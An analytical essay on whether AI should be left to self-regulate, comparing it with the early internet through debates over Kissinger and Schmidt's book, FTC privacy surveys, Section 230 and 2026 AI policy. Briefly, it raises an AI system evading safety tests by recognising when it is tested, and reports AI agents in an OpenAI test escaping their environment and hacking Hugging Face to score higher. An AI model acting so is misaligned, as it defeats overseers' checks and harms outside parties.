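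Arms control is a better model for AI weapons than for network platforms. Kissinger said that academics in the nuclear age still felt part of a governmental process. The government they advised owned the bombs, whereas platforms belong to companies, and a discussion group cannot make a company give up a ranking system that earns it money. The commission's two jobs could also conflict, because if it found some use of AI harmful, that might be a reason to let another country lead in it.

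In a stronger proposal, Kissinger and colleagues suggest that societies could allow an AI system into use only after its creators have shown in tests that it is reliable, a rule backed by certification, monitoring and trained auditors. They point out that people often cannot explain their skills either, and that societies cope by licensing professionals.

Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in his Issues in Science and Technology review, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, that a smart system could evade such a test. Volkswagen's cars met emissions rules only in testing mode, and Uber used data from its app to avoid the authorities. *The Age of AI* finds it reassuring that a system with a fixed algorithm cannot develop new behaviour after its tests. That is little help against Rotenberg's Volkswagen example, because a car's software can behave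 differently on the road without changing after the test, as long as it can recognise when it is being tested.

Schmidt was much less friendly to an actual law, the AI rules that the European Union published in draft in 2021. Techzine's *Ex-Google CEO says EU's AI bill is a big setback for Europe* reports his warning that the transparency requirements would be "very harmful to Europe". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Rotenberg asked how the United States could advance democratic values in AI. Kissinger said he did not yet have an answer. Schmidt said he had "ridiculed" the European draft because it was so tough that it would "effectively kill the AI industry in Europe".

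His complaint has a real basis, because a strict demand for explanations could rule out some very useful systems if developers cannot say what those systems have learned. But *The Age of AI* responds to this difficulty by calling for testing and oversight, so the difficulty does not justify leaving the companies alone.

### Is AI inevitable?

More broadly, Rotenberg criticizes *The Age of AI* for treating the advance of AI as inevitable. He cites the book's warning that people who try to halt that advance will "merely cede the future" to others with more courage, and its remark that failing to use AI where it outperforms humans may come to seem "perverse or even negligent".

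Rotenberg is right about how Kissinger and colleagues see the development of AI. They write that "we may have no choice but to foster AI", and Kissinger told TIME that it was too late to eliminate it. Rotenberg is less fair to them about how people should use it. They insist that humans still control AI and that societies must decide which parts of life to reserve for human intelligence. He also accuses them of arguing that people should accept an AI's refusal of credit without an explanation, but the book warns that unexplained decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, may produce "a Kafkaesque feeling".

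Like the cyberlibertarians Winner described, Kissinger and colleagues assume that the technology is coming, but they do not assume that it will set people free. Even if they are right, a government could forbid a particular use of AI without halting the whole field, just as American officials stopped Citibank's cards from paying for online gambling without stopping the internet.

### Does the book shield the companies?

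Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in The American Prospect (2021) that The Age of AI presents large technology companies as too important to the national interest to regulate or break up, and proposes remedies that would enrich them. They noted that most of the book's examples of AI came from Google, its parent company or firms it had bought. They also argued that describing AI as inevitable benefits these companies by hiding the public's choice about whether to adopt it at all.

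This goes too far as a description of the book's view of regulation. Kissinger and colleagues propose tests before release. They also make one of the standard arguments for regulation, that no company will give up a use of AI that its rivals have adopted, so limits will have to apply across a whole society or internationally.

Whittaker and Suchman have a stronger case on breaking up companies. Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations that technology companies tend towards monopoly and that something must limit this, but his reason was that no country will accept another country's monopoly in a major technology. Schmidt wrote in his 2022 essay that antitrust action at home and the drive to lead abroad might push American development "in opposing directions". He also wanted more federal research money to help the United States win "network platform competitions". These positions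 do little to address the worry that Kissinger originally took to Google, that a single American company decides what an American reads.

Schmidt's later statements support the charge better than the book does. In 2021 he told TIME that AI was "too powerful to be done by tech alone". Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that Schmidt said nobody outside the industry understood the technology well enough to set reasonable boundaries. He preferred "an agreement among the key players" to early government rules, which he expected to be too restrictive. He still wanted guardrails against the worst behaviour and international agreement on what that was, but he wanted the companies to make the first rules.

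He has continued to criticize Europe. Hersey (2025) reports in *US, UK have 'winning' AI regulation strategy, unlike EU* that in February 2025 he called the American and British approach to AI regulation a "winning strategy". He blamed Europe's weakness on both its fragmented markets and its strong rules. He made a similar case on BBC radio, and ITPro's *Europe could do it, but it's chosen not to do it* took its title from his remarks.

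In July 2026 Schmidt joined more than 200 people, most of them economists, in signing a public letter that asked policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI in a direction that benefits humanity (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*). His signature suggests that he now accepts a larger role for government, but the letter is general enough that someone could sign it and still oppose most actual laws.

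That November, after American elections exposed public hostility to AI and its data centres, Schmidt complained to Axios that the industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and talks only about the negatives. Eric Hal Schwartz replied in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* that millions of people have used chatbots themselves and can appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy about the rest. In 2021, by contrast, Schmidt had regretted not warning people about the internet in time.

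## The warning against letting AI companies regulate themselves

AI optimists believe that advanced AI will bring very large benefits, and some see regulation as the main danger to those benefits. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and now invests in technology companies, argues this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he calls deaths caused by slowing it "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle. He also writes that technology is "liberatory" and that anyone with a good attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute, which is close to Barlow's promise that anyone may enter cyberspace.

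Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects benefits at least as large. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it could speed up the discovery of major biological tools tenfold or more. But he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He adds that the internet may have helped autocrats more than democrats.

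Amodei keeps a version of the 1990s hope. If democracies control the most powerful AI, he writes, they might give every dissident an AI adviser that dictators cannot block. That condition makes his claim more careful than Barlow's forecast, but people would still reach the adviser over networks that governments can cut, as Iran's government did for 88 days. Most of the students in Chen and Yang's study also ignored foreign news when they had an easy way to read it.

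The two men disagree most about regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to be able to block dangerous ones, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. He wants lighter rules for some of what AI produces, such as new drugs.

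### The argument from the internet

Critics of AI self-regulation have used the internet as a precedent since at least May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by saying that Congress had failed on social media, as Carlton and Neikrie (2023) reported. Their argument has three premises:

1. The United States left the internet industry largely to regulate itself.
2. This allowed harms that earlier rules would have reduced.
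3. AI is similar to the internet industry in the respects that matter.

They conclude that governments should not leave AI to self-regulation.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, focuses mainly on power. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and the former antitrust official Bill Baer write that Google, Amazon and Meta fought regulation so that they could make their own rules, and that "Big Tech has become 'Big AI.'" Georg Riekeles, a European policy analyst, blames both the companies and the belief that "Internet equals democracy." In testimony to Canadian MPs, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said this belief had helped persuade lawmakers that self-regulation would work. He thought the European Union's two main platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, had come ten years late.

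In their essay *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders name five features of social media that they expect AI to share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They say the biggest mistake of that period was leaving social media "an unregulated space".

The case against self-regulation also depends on government rules working better than the companies' own. The Communications Decency Act shows that early rules can be bad. Wheeler acknowledges this problem in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), warning that lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". He would rather regulate how the technology's owners behave than its technical details.

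### How far the internet industry regulated itself

Courts and Congress made rules for the early internet, so "unregulated" is not quite the right word for it. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts and lets the service remove objectionable material in good faith without becoming liable. This protection does not extend to federal criminal law or copyright. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that the protection applied even after someone had told the company about a defamatory post.

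Section 230 encouraged companies to police their services and removed much of the legal penalty for doing it badly. Congress did this deliberately, and the law stopped courts from developing their own rules.

In its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the Clinton administration extended the preference for self-regulation to online commerce in general. The first principle was that the private sector should lead. The administration wanted governments to enforce contracts and protect intellectual property, but on privacy it supported industry codes and promised to reconsider if they did not work.

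The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, then checked whether they worked. It judged websites by four principles: notice (telling people what data a site collects), choice (letting them decide whether it can be used for other purposes), access (letting them see and correct their data), and security (keeping the data safe).

| Year | Main sample | Sites that said anything about their data practices | Sites with fuller protection | The FTC's advice |
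|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 674 commercial sites | 14% | about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy | A law to protect children; more time for industry on the rest |
| 1999 | 361 busy sites | 66% | about 10% addressed all four principles | No general privacy law yet |
| 2000 | 335 busy sites | 88% | 20% at least partly followed all four principles | A general privacy law |

Congress passed the children's law in 1998. For everyone else, the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, gave the industry until the end of that year to show progress. The FTC found the 1999 figures, from a survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University, encouraging enough to keep waiting. In 2000 it voted to stop waiting, by only three votes to two.

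Companies responded to the threat of a law, but mostly by posting notices, which cost little. In 2000 only 8 per cent of the main sample displayed a seal from a private programme meant to check whether sites kept their promises. The busiest sites did better, with 42 per cent at least partly following all four principles. The improvement since 1998 is smaller than it looks, because the first survey did not limit its main sample to busy sites.

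Congress did not pass the general law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said he would enforce existing rules instead of asking for new ones. The United States therefore kept relying on self-regulation for privacy after the FTC had measured the results and called them inadequate. Sanders and Schneier (2025) were still complaining in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that the country had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

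### Whether earlier rules would have helped

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the same years. In his chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), edited by Mark Jamison, he writes that the best thing about the Act was that it mostly left online services alone. It kept telephone and cable companies under detailed regulation. Three of the FCC's main orders on sharing telephone networks ran to 1,575 pages, and wireless and fibre soon made much of the dispute over sharing irrelevant. Online services, meanwhile, grew very fast, and Thierer considers Section 230 a catalyst for that growth.

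The comparison is useful because both industries operated in the same country at the same time. But starting a website was also far cheaper than laying telephone lines, so online services might have grown faster even under equal rules. John Mayo, an economist writing in the same collection, says that the Act's effects are hard to assess because it coincided with the rise of the internet and mobile phones. A European directive of 2000 also protected hosting services from liability for illegal material they did not know about, yet Europe produced few large platforms. Legal protection was evidently not enough to produce them, although it may still have been necessary.

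Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, also disagrees with Thierer in that collection. He thinks policymakers underestimated the long-term effects of Section 230, and he wants a bipartisan commission for AI. Jamison replies that such a commission would write rules that freeze a changing industry.

In *Superagency* (2025), Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, and the writer Greg Beato likewise credit the light regulation of the 1990s with much of the internet's success. They also argue that releasing AI early and improving it as people use it makes it safer, because millions of users will find faults that no regulator could have predicted. Hoffman is less hostile to regulation than Andreessen, but he mostly wants rules to come after people have experience with the technology.

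That method works when faults appear quickly and companies have a reason to fix them. On the early web, companies had little reason to fix privacy problems, since sites profited from data whose later uses visitors could not see. The method also offers little protection against accidents before release. In July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

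Thierer and the critics could both be right, because light rules could have produced both a successful industry and avoidable harm. The case for a particular rule depends on whether it would have prevented enough harm to justify the burden it imposed. The FTC's 2000 proposal is a good test case because it was specific and available at the time. It would probably have given Americans more control over their data, but it would have done little about engagement ranking, whose measured effects are smaller than many critics assume.

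Privacy law has drawbacks too. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, compared Google's app store before and after Europe's strict data law took effect in 2018, and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. The gain in privacy is much harder to measure. The case that earlier rules would have reduced harm is therefore good for privacy but fairly weak for political hostility. Even for privacy, it does not settle whether the rules would have been worth it.

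### Where AI differs

AI became an industry of large firms much earlier in its commercial life than the internet did. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. The internet began as a publicly funded project, and David Clark, its chief protocol architect in the 1980s, remembers "just twelve dudes in a room". Concentration gives companies more money for lobbying, but it also gives governments fewer firms to supervise, which is how France and New York enforced their laws online. Models that anyone can download and run are an exception, and one panellist quoted by Broadband Breakfast said nobody knows how to deal with them.

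Clark doubts that AI will end up with a single winner. In *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (2026), he told Woods that AI is not a "tippy" market, because one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. He is right that the network effect is weaker in AI, but a market can concentrate in other ways. Wheeler told a panel in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). Sanders and Schneier expect people to stay with an assistant that has learned a lot about them, unless the law lets them take that information elsewhere. But by May 2026 Wheeler thought the outcome for applications built on AI models was still open, as he and Asad Ramzanali wrote in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (2026).

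If Clark is right, the warning about monopoly is weaker, but the case against self-regulation may be stronger, because competition puts any company that is careful at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem using the prisoner's dilemma from game theory: every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Companies cannot easily solve this by writing better rules for themselves.

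In *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark* (2026), Clark maintains that the internet did more good than harm, but he does not use its history to argue for leaving AI alone. He says that regulators arrived 15 to 20 years too late and knew too little, and he is encouraged that the discussion about AI has started sooner.

Some AI developers also ask for regulation. Amodei has proposed rules, and OpenAI said in June 2026 that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Mark Zuckerberg also asked for new internet rules in 2019, when Facebook was already dominant, so AI developers differ less from internet companies on this point than they seem to. Established companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which is why Andreessen lists regulatory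 capture among his enemies. A company's request for a law is better evidence that it wants to be regulated when the law would restrict the company itself, for example by letting regulators block its next model.

### How AI companies behaved in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of a company's own precautions. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause model training. The pause was sensible, but it came only after the agents had hacked another company. A government cannot check how bad such a breach was if it does not know about it, and the rules Amodei proposed in June would require companies to report serious incidents promptly.

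Some of the people who build these systems doubt that companies can slow down together without help. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July, staff at leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where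 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic's delay in releasing its next AI model shows that a company can restrain itself under competition, at least briefly. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the delay was probably not very expensive. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said of earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions" (Fortune, 2026).

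Amodei does not present the delay as a substitute for law. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei used the same essay to call for mandatory testing, independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and limits on training models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

### What the law requires now

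The European Union no longer relies on self-regulation for the most capable models. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Companies can still use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

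The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. California's law lets developers write and amend their own safety standards but requires them to be honest about those standards, so it is partly self-regulation. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that campaigners accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without meeting its own standards, which OpenAI denies. A court ruling on that question would show how much force the law has.

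President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. After Congress declined to forbid state regulation, he signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state AI laws, and Wheeler and Baer objected that the framework hardly mentioned the companies' responsibility. A narrower draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state law only on the safety of the most advanced models and on catastrophic risk.

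The same administration has intervened heavily in particular cases. Fortune reported in July that the administration had been restricting and selectively releasing advanced models for two months "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The government can therefore stop an American AI company from releasing a model, but it has not set out in law when it will do so.

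Supporters of overriding state AI laws also cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Thierer praises it for preventing states and cities from protecting local telephone monopolies, and so helping national networks grow. But the R Street Institute's *Beyond Preemption* points out that Congress combined that step with a comprehensive national framework. If Congress overrode state AI laws without setting federal requirements, it would be copying only half of what it did in 1996.
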